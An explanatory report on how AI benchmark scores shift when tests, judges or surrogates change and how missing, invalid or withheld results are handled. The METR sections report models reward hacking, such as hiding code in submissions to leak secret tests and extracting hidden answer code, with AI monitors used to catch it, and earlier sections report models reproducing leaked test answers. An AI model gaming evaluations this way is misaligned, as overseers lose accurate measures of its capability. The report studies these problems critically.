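An index that people follow for several years rarely keeps the same tests throughout. Substitution means replacing part of a metric while keeping its name. A developer can replace an old test with a new one. It can switch the grader from people to an AI model, or from one AI model to another. It can also measure something convenient, such as whether a program passes automatic checks, instead of the outcome people care about, such as whether anyone can use the program. Each of these changes can raise or lower a score even when the model being tested hasn't changed.

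### Why tests wear out

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get past 93% without cheating. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be due to chance.

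Saturation looks different on METR's best-known test, which estimates the length, in hours of human work, of the programming tasks a model can complete. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, the test can no longer put an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

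The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, is expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long each task takes a person. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would first have to find a good programmer who is free for a month.

Tests also become less useful when their answers leak into training data or their questions turn out to be faulty, and both happened to SWE-bench Verified.

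### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench tests whether a model can make real repairs to software. Each problem pairs a report of a bug or missing feature, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, with the automatic tests that came with the project's own fix. The model is given the report and the code but not the tests, and its repair must pass them all. Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched models.

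OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the top score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the problems were at fault. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

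- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details that the problem does not ask for. One test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check extra functions. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover that bug and two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

These rates don't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI audited only 138 that models found hard. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If a model cannot pass any of those 82 on skill alone, the highest score it can reach through skill is 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

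OpenAI's other reason was that answers had leaked into training data. It had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, and all three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some of them. This shows that the models had seen part of the test in training, but not how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is a better clue to the size of the effect. Those problems are worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem test, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests require but the description does not spell out, along with the software version that introduced it.

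OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and software engineers counted 249.

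The top-scoring model passes 80.3% of the tasks and fails only 144, so even by the lower count it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents classified only about 30 tasks as broken in the model's favour, with tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes. So at least 26 of the broken tasks it passed had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. The model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the auditors may have judged the tasks too harshly. In any case, 80.3% is a poor estimate of how often the model can repair software.

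### Linking an old scale to a new one

When a new test replaces an old one, scores usually change abruptly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, combines its results in an Intelligence Index. In January 2026 it replaced three of the index's older tests, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reports a top score of 50, down from 73 in the previous version. If a developer had promised to act when a model reached 60, the top score would have met that condition in December but not in January.

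Linking is the work of finding out which score on the new test corresponds to a given score on the old one. The simplest way is to run the same models on both. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on the old test and 20, 35 and 50 on the new one. A straight line fits all three:

new score = 1.5 × old score − 70

If a later model scores 65 on the new test, its equivalent on the old scale is (65 + 70) ÷ 1.5 = 90. But no shared model scored above 80 on the old test, so this conversion is valid only if the line continues past 80. Developers tend to replace a test when the best models have saturated it, which is when the old scores carry the least information about those models. It is better to run both tests on the same models while the old test still separates the best ones.

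Another way is to include the same set of questions, called an anchor test, in every version. Exam boards do this to compare pupils from different years. Suppose model X scores 60% on version 1 and 50% on the anchor questions, and a later model Y scores 58% on version 2 and 60% on the anchor questions. Y is 10 points better on identical questions but 2 points lower overall, so version 2 is about 12 points harder, assuming a point means much the same on each test. Unlike exam boards, AI developers can also give the new test to an old model, if it is still available.

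Every link has some error, and the errors accumulate. If a scale passes through four replacements and each link adds an independent error of 2 points, the total is:

√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points

The total is less than 8 because independent errors partly cancel. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total is 8. With an anchor test, each version links directly to the anchor, so comparing any two versions takes only two links and gives an error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, however many versions came in between.

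That advantage lasts only while the anchor stays secret and unsaturated. If its answers leak, later models will score higher on the anchor without becoming more capable. The designer will conclude that the models have improved and that the new versions of the test are harder than they are, and the error will spread to every score on the scale.

Linking also assumes that both tests measure the same property. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a news report on the October 2026 version of the index, shows the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. (The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still awaiting release.) A single conversion based on the leading closed models would therefore be wrong by several points for the open ones. Version 5 put 60% of its weight on private questions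 or hidden answers, and the report concludes that this removed gains that came from practising on public questions. That is plausible, but version 5 also gave more weight to practical tasks, and open models may be weaker at those.

For long-term comparisons, Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which places models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale.

### Humanity's Last Exam becomes HLE-Diamond

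Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI produced as a successor to tests like MMLU. The difficulty of the questions also makes them hard to check. In *HLE-Verified*, a project from Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only 668 of the questions unchanged, repaired another 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Those gains may be slightly overstated, since AI models helped to check the questions and suggest repairs, though human experts made the final decisions.

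HLE-Diamond, a revision by HLE's own developers, has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge. The developers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index, and it warns against comparing scores on the two. Its HLE results covered 2,158 questions, none with images, while 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions have images. Models that cannot process images still have to answer all 1,000, so one that failed every image question could score at most 72.8%.

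Gemini 3.1 led HLE with 44.7% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October. The 23-point difference reflects real progress, the removal of faulty questions and a different selection of the remaining questions. If the corrections raised scores as much as those in HLE-Verified did, they would account for 7 to 10 of the 23 points, but measuring their effect would require running the same model on both versions.

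There may be less reason to worry that a different mix of subjects would change what the exam measures. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed the answers of 29 models and found that one general factor dominated. The subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. This result favours linking, but the analysis covers only the multiple-choice questions and suggests that they may separate the strongest models poorly.

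Which comparisons remain valid after a change of version depends on what the two scores share:

| Comparison | Valid? |
|---|---|
| Two models on the same version, with the same grader and settings | Yes |
| A new model and an old model that the evaluator has rerun on the new version | Yes |
| One model's score on the old version and another's on the new | Only with a link |
| The order of models on the old and new versions | Only for models that took both |
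| The growth rate across several versions | Only with the accumulated linking error |
| A new score and a target set on the old version | Only after converting the target |

Scores on a new version of a test can sometimes be converted almost exactly to scores on the old one. Artificial Analysis shortened CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems, by dropping 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves 20 of the remaining 40 scores 50% on this harder subset. If it also solves all 30 dropped problems, it scores 50 out of 70, or 71%, on the full set. The conversion works for strong models but not for weaker ones, which may fail some of the 30.

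### A new judge for the same answers

Human experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI model, known as a judge, to decide whether an answer is correct. A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers that are really correct, then:

measured score = p × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

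Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot correct for a change of judge, because the effect on a model's score depends on how good the model is. Suppose the old judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a better judge accepts 98% and 2%. When the better judge replaces the old one, the score of a strong model that is right 80% of the time rises from 74% to 78.8%, while the score of a weak model that is right 20% of the time falls from 26% to 21.2%. The gap between them grows from 48 points to 57.6, although neither model has changed.

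In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three tests, including HLE, with a single newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its agreement with human graders. Most models' scores on the index changed by less than one point, and the largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2. The same update revised the tasks and grading of a fourth test, so replacing the judges may not explain all of these changes.

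An index also dilutes the effect. In the next version, the three tests together carried 30% of the weight, so an average shift of 9 points on them would move the index by 2.7 points. A 9-point shift could decide whether a model meets a target based on a single test.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used both AI and human graders, though they graded the benchmark's tasks, not models. The supervised agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and the engineers 34.1%, so replacing the engineers with the agents would have lowered the share of tasks judged broken by nearly 7 percentage points. They disagreed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI describes the agents' labelling as conservative.

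Evaluators sometimes have to change judges because a model is no longer available. Artificial Analysis replaced two Gemini judges after Google withdrew the models. An open-weight judge avoids this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. Small differences in the judge's instructions can also change results, even with the same questions and the same judge. Scale AI warns that this can happen with borderline answers on HLE, such as when the judge must decide whether a number is precise enough, and asks evaluators to publish the judge and prompt they used.

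A change of judge is the easiest replacement to check, because the evaluator can keep the models' answers, have both judges grade them, and publish both scores. Human graders can then review a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree. SpaceXAI could have done this when it moved from MASK to MASK-Rectified.

### When a stand-in replaces the outcome

Medical researchers have long measured one thing in place of another. Waiting for patients to die or recover can take years, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as blood pressure or tumour size.

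The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that people who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, believing the drugs saved lives. CAST admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had been shown to suppress, and gave them either a drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

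In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that a surrogate has to meet. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. The whole effect of the treatment must pass through the surrogate. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome and that the treatment affect both. Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, so two patients with equally regular heartbeats did not face the same risk if only one of them took the drug.

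SWE-bench grades code with automatic checks called unit tests. Passing them is a surrogate for writing code that a project could use. The "treatment" is whatever changed between two models, such as a new training method. Prentice's condition then requires that code that passes the tests is equally likely to be usable whichever model wrote it, and the same for code that fails.

Suppose the old model's code passes the tests 50% of the time. Of the passing code, 80% is usable, as is 20% of the failing code, because some tests reject good work. So 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of its code is usable. The new model's code passes 70% of the time. If the condition holds, those two shares stay the same, and 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of its code is usable. A gain of 20 points on the tests then corresponds to a gain of 12 points in usable code.

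Now suppose that the new model learned in training what tests look for, and only 60% of its passing code is usable. The total usable share is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The test score has risen by 20 points, but the code has become slightly worse. In CAST, too, the measure improved while the patients did worse.

OpenAI's audits give reasons to doubt this condition. A model that remembers the function name a test requires will pass where an equally good programmer fails, and a test that checks too little will accept incomplete repairs. Either problem can raise the pass rate without making the code more useful. Human reviewers reject much of the code that passes, as a later section describes.

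Unit tests are still useful. They are cheap and quick, anyone can repeat them, and code that fails a fair test is usually bad code. No surrogate meets Prentice's condition perfectly, but a designer can work with one that falls modestly short if someone has measured the gap. Measuring it requires people to judge a sample of passing and failing code from each model, which is the work the surrogate was meant to avoid. The sample can be small, but a new one is needed when training methods change, just as evidence that a surrogate works for one class of drugs does not show that it works for another.

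FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that Artificial Analysis added to its index in October 2026, comes closer to measuring whether code that passes tests is also usable. It combines hidden tests with criteria for whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. But an AI judge applies those criteria, and its errors affect the score.

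### When to be suspicious

A developer has a strong case for replacing a test if the test's fault is visible without looking at the developer's own score. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* lists several such signs, including sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best models, leaked answers, and scores that rise while results in real use do not. The developer should run the old and new tests side by side for a while, and convert both the score and the target to the new test's scale.

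OpenAI's decision on SWE-bench Verified looks sound on the first count. The company published its audit method and worked examples, tested rival models as well as its own, and later reported that its preferred successor had similar faults. It handled the successor less well. Both tests took their tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers had written the checks for one particular repair, so the same faults were likely to return. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* criticises this habit of replacing a failed test without asking why it failed. OpenAI did ask why after the second audit, and now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

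An easier test or a more lenient judge helps a developer that wants a high score, but a harder test helps one that has to act when a score crosses a danger threshold. Leading models scored about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, while top scores on the harder SWE-Bench Pro started at 23.3%. A developer that had promised to act at 85% on the old test would have needed a lower threshold on the new one to keep the same commitment. Keeping 85% would have delayed action by months, even though the commitment would have looked unchanged.

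Timing is the other warning sign. A change made after a near miss may have been designed to suit that model's result, even if every argument for it is true. Announcing the change before testing the model rules this out. Suppose two ways of converting the old scale to the new are equally defensible, and each has an independent, normally distributed error of 2 points. A developer that always picks the more flattering one gains 2/√π, or about 1.1 points, on average. A reviewer who looks at each replacement separately would find nothing wrong, but over four replacements the developer gains about 4.5 points, more than the 4 points of error expected from honest linking.

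It therefore helps to list all of a developer's replacements and note which way each one moved the result. If each change were equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, four favourable changes in a row would happen by chance one time in sixteen. A run like that justifies asking for the old scores but does not prove gaming.

A developer can also benefit from keeping a test that is no longer informative. A safety test that every model passes takes no effort to keep and always produces a favorable result. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* proposes that every major evaluation should expire unless someone periodically shows that it still works. A developer would then have to justify keeping a test as well as replacing it.

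## Handling missing, invalid and unreported results

Even a test that deserves its place in a metric does not always produce a result. This happens in five main ways:

- Nobody ran the test. When METR moved its time-horizon estimates to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.
- The run crashed or ran out of time.
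- The model refused to do the task.
- The evaluator voided the run because the model cheated.
- Somebody has the score but has not published it.

Imputation means replacing a missing result with a value. An evaluator can do this openly by entering a zero or an estimate. It also happens unnoticed when evaluators average only the available results, which gives the same answer as filling every gap with the model's own average. Many evaluators do this without mentioning it. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a project on shortening benchmarks, had 47,521 gaps among 1.1 million results and filled some of the gaps with a model's own average.

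### Why the reason for a gap matters

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what determines which results are missing, and statisticians still use his classification.

Results are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to the scores, the models or the tasks. *CollabEval* (2026), a method for making tests cheaper, creates such gaps on purpose. It runs a new model on a random selection of prompts and estimates the remaining scores using results from other models. Random gaps make a score less precise but do not bias it.

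Results are called "missing at random" when the gaps depend only on things the evaluator has recorded. Suppose a test has 50 short tasks and 50 long ones. To save money, the evaluator runs all the short tasks but only 10 long ones, chosen at random. A model passes 40 short tasks and 4 long ones, or 44 out of 60, which is 73%. That is too high because most of the runs were on short tasks, which the model passes more often. The evaluator knows the length of every task and can therefore correct the score. The model passed 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones, and each type makes up half the test, so its score on the full test should be about 60%.

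Results are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing score itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. A developer that publishes only its good results creates such gaps, but they can also arise without any intent to mislead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and METR is confident in the figure, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The strongest models may therefore be the ones without an estimate, which would make the published trend too low. Leaving out unreleased models causes a similar problem, discussed in the next section. The available scores can't show whether results are missing for this reason, so a reviewer has to find out why each one is missing.

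A low overall rate of missing results can also hide a high rate for one model. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, is missing only 1.15% of its outputs. But 77 of the 232 missing outputs are from GPT-5.6 Luna's workplace-chat results. That is more than a quarter of the 270 outputs expected there, and six of the 27 chat scenarios are missing entirely. The benchmark averages the available outputs and does not penalise missing ones. When its developers rescored all 18 models on only the scenarios that every model had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places, though each stayed within its published margin of error.

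### One set of results, several scores

Suppose a developer has promised that its model will complete at least 80% of 100 tasks. The model passes 70 and fails 10, and the other 20 runs are invalid. If the developer drops the invalid runs, the score is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 70%. The only certain statement is that the true figure lies between two bounds:

lower bound = passes ÷ all tasks = 70%

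upper bound = (passes + invalid runs) ÷ all tasks = 90%

Whether the developer has met its target depends entirely on the rule for invalid runs. The model should pass if it would have completed at least 10 of the 20 tasks had every run been valid, but the valid runs alone are not enough to show whether it would have.

The valid runs may indicate how the invalid ones would have scored. Suppose 60 of the valid runs were on short tasks, with 56 passes, and 20 were on long tasks, with 14 passes. If all 20 invalid runs were on similar long tasks, the model would have passed about 70% of them, or 14. The predicted score across all 100 runs would then be 84%.

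Rubin's method of multiple imputation fills the gaps many times with random draws instead of once with the best guess. Each round first draws a plausible pass rate for long tasks, because 14 out of 20 is only an estimate, and then draws 20 passes or failures at that rate. The random passes and failures contribute about 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2 to the variance in the number of passes, and the uncertain pass rate contributes another 4.2. The total of 8.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.9 tasks. The score is still 84%, but with a 95% range of roughly 78% to 90%, so the developer has probably met its target.

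| Rule for the 20 invalid runs | Score | How many would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 87.5% | 17.5, the same rate as in the valid runs |
| Count them as failures | 70% | None |
| Assume the worst case | 70% for a score to reach, 90% for a limit to stay under | None, or all 20 |
| Predict from task length | 84% | 14 |
| Multiple imputation | 84%, range about 78–90% | About 14, give or take 6 |
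| Report bounds | 70–90% | Anything from 0 to 20 |

Dropping invalid runs is reasonable when the cause has nothing to do with the model, such as a power cut at the data centre. Repeating them until they are valid has much the same effect. METR restarts runs when its own equipment breaks, which seems fair. Restarting would be less fair if the model had caused the crash by filling up the disk, since it would do the same on a customer's machine. Dropping invalid runs is the easiest rule to abuse. If the developer in the example shortens the time limit and counts timed-out runs as invalid, and 5 of the 10 failures become timeouts, its score rises to 70 ÷ 75, or 93%.

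Counting invalid runs as failures removes that temptation, and it suits crashes and timeouts that users would also experience. But it unfairly lowers a model's score when the test is at fault. On a test of dangerous capabilities, counting a refusal or crash as a failure makes the model look safer. The worst-case rule avoids this by always assuming the result least favorable to the developer, which also gives the developer a reason to complete its runs. But a developer missing many results through no fault of its own could fail a test that its model would easily have passed.

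Predicting the missing results uses the most evidence, so it is a sensible way to follow a trend. Multiple imputation adds a margin of error that accounts for the uncertainty about those results. Both methods rely on invalid runs resembling valid runs on similar tasks, which is doubtful if, for example, the model cheated on exactly the tasks it could not solve. Bounds don't require this assumption. The distance between them equals the share of missing results, so they are usually narrow enough to show whether the developer has met a target when 2% of runs are invalid, but often too wide when 20% are. If the target lies between the bounds, the accurate conclusion is that nobody knows yet whether the developer has met it.

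Some metrics have a rule for unusable answers built into their formula. The honesty test MASK, for instance, counts evasive answers in the model's favour. Grok 2's dishonesty rate was 63% under this rule. It would have been 82% if its evasive or otherwise unclassifiable answers had been dropped, and 86% if they had been counted as dishonest.

### Ranking models with incomplete scores

Missing results cause more trouble when evaluators compare many models, because different models may be missing results from different tests. Evaluators usually average the available scores, which favours models that weren't given a hard test. In the section on combining results, model A's average was 0.767. It would have been 0.95 if the developer had not run the hijacking test.

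*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposed using rankings instead. If system A beat system B on a task where system C was not tested, C could rank above both, between them or below both. If these three orders are equally likely, C beats A in one of them and B in two. The method computes such fractions for every pair of systems on every task, then ranks the systems by the sum of their fractions. This amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats.

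To test the method, the researchers deleted scores at random from four collections of language tests and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full data. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their method's rankings stayed closer to its full-data rankings than averaging's did, by more than 10 points of rank correlation. On GLUE, a set of older language tasks, their method and averaging ranked the same system first in only 10% of the trials.

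Himmi and colleagues deleted the scores at random, so their results do not show how well the method works when a developer picks which tests to skip. It would work poorly in that case. In the example, C gets 1/3 of a point against A and 2/3 against B, which adds up to one point, the same as for finishing second. A developer that expects its system to finish last therefore gains a point by not running the test.

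Later work tries to predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model with two numbers and each benchmark with two more, chosen so that together they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible, and then uses these numbers to predict the missing scores. When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points, and 4.83 points for newly released models with five known scores each.

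That is accurate enough to help someone decide whether a test is worth running, which is the use Zeng and Papailiopoulos have in mind. But half of the errors are larger than 4.6 points, so a prediction of 84% is not enough to show that a model has reached 80%. How far to trust a prediction also depends on which answers are missing. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes models that have answered some of a test's questions from those that have answered none. When a model has answered none, the prediction uses only results from other tests and other models, so it is likely to miss a weakness that only this test would expose, and safety tests exist largely to find such weaknesses.

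The error figures are also limited because researchers can check predictions only against published scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which predicts scores from the same collection, notes that there is no ground truth for scores that were missing to begin with. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the gaps are not random, because popular models and popular benchmarks are over-represented. If developers also tend to hold back poor results, a method that learns from published scores will predict values that are too high for the unpublished ones. Some capability indices fill gaps with a statistical model of this general kind without displaying the filled-in values, as the next section describes for Anthropic's.

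### Runs in which the model cheated

METR's time horizon can depend heavily on how invalid runs are treated. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a skilled person needs for the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids.

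OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
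|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Dropping the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The metric alone could not support that conclusion, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

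Even rare cheating can have a large effect on results. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had an AI monitor check 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and staff confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 runs, less than 4% of the total, as failures cut the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

METR also found seven faulty tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the cheating runs as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the main estimate. METR called this way of excluding tasks highly biased because staff had looked for faults only in failed runs. Staff would have missed any fault that helped the model pass. The same risk exists whenever evaluators examine disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones, so any check for invalid runs should cover both passes and failures.

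The number of cheating runs an evaluator finds depends on how thoroughly it looks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how staff first inspected unusually high scores on a set of AI research tasks. They then examined every run on the affected tasks and found far more attempts at cheating, many of which had failed to raise the score. On other tasks, they used an AI model to search for suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms. The monitor for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 95% of known examples from other models, but that figure does not cover unknown kinds of cheating.

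Counting cheating as failure is a good rule for a contest, since it stops a model from benefiting by cheating. But it is a doubtful way to estimate ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly and taken an easier route. When the score is supposed to warn of danger, this rule makes a model appear less capable the more it cheats. If the evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again, they can score an honest attempt instead of guessing.

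METR's human data also has gaps, because METR bases the length of most tasks on how long people took to complete them and leaves out the people who failed. If many people gave up on a task that the fastest finished in two hours, two hours probably understates its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A target based on the horizon's growth would therefore be less affected by this problem than one based on its length in hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

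More long tasks would reduce the influence of any single run. In November 2026, METR added tasks far longer than the original ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Results that exist but stay private

If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the best three, the other seven results are missing because they were lower. These data are missing not at random, so averaging the three published results overstates the average across all ten.

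A missing result is stronger evidence of a poor score when the developer could easily have reported it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if a seller can prove the quality of its goods at no cost, buyers should take a lack of proof as a sign of the worst quality, because a seller with better goods would prove it. A missing AI test result is weaker evidence, since running a test costs money and readers often cannot tell whether the developer ran it. The evidence is stronger when the developer has published results from the same test for every earlier model.

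Results from outside evaluators can also stay private. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its report. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions based on non-public information, so readers should not treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

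The best-documented dispute over selective publication concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to identify models that providers were testing under other names.

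"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the image leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard. Providers did not have to publish these variants' scores. The paper discloses that some of its researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers did not have the private scores, so their evidence shows that Meta could choose among many variants but not how much it gained by choosing.

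Statistics can tell us what to expect if the variants were all equally good. Suppose each measured score is the same true score plus a normally distributed error, and measure the errors in standard errors. The chance that all 27 errors fall below a value x is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one does. Setting this to one half gives:

Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27) = 0.975, so x = 1.95

In half of all cases, then, the best of the 27 scores is at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 2.0. It grows slowly with the number of variants:

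| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to the live leaderboard twice, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

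The study's simulated gains are less reliable. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators objected that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Their own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the table above if the standard error is about 5 points. They also argued that:

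- any provider may test as many variants as it likes, if there is capacity, under a policy public since March 2024;
- the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise;
- choosing the best variant is useful, because it helps providers to release better models;
- the excess disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

The point about noise is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a provider that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. The argument about better models is partly right, because if the variants really differ, some of the winner's lead is real and helps users, though the rest is luck.

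New votes reduce the excess in a score that came from luck, and how quickly they do so depends on whether the operators keep counting the old votes. LMArena planned to label a score provisional if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. If the provider had chosen its best model using 2,000 votes, and the published score combined old and new votes, about half of the excess would remain when the label was removed, while a score based only on the new votes would have none.

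Neither remedy helps if the provider releases a different model from the one visitors voted on. The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the operators publish every variant's score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would help more than the limit. Readers could average all 27 scores and, if the variants were equally good, reduce the standard error from 11 points to about 2. Publishing only the number of variants would also help, because readers who know that a score is the best of 27 can use the table to judge how much of it may be luck.

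## A worked case: Anthropic's capability index and its acceleration threshold

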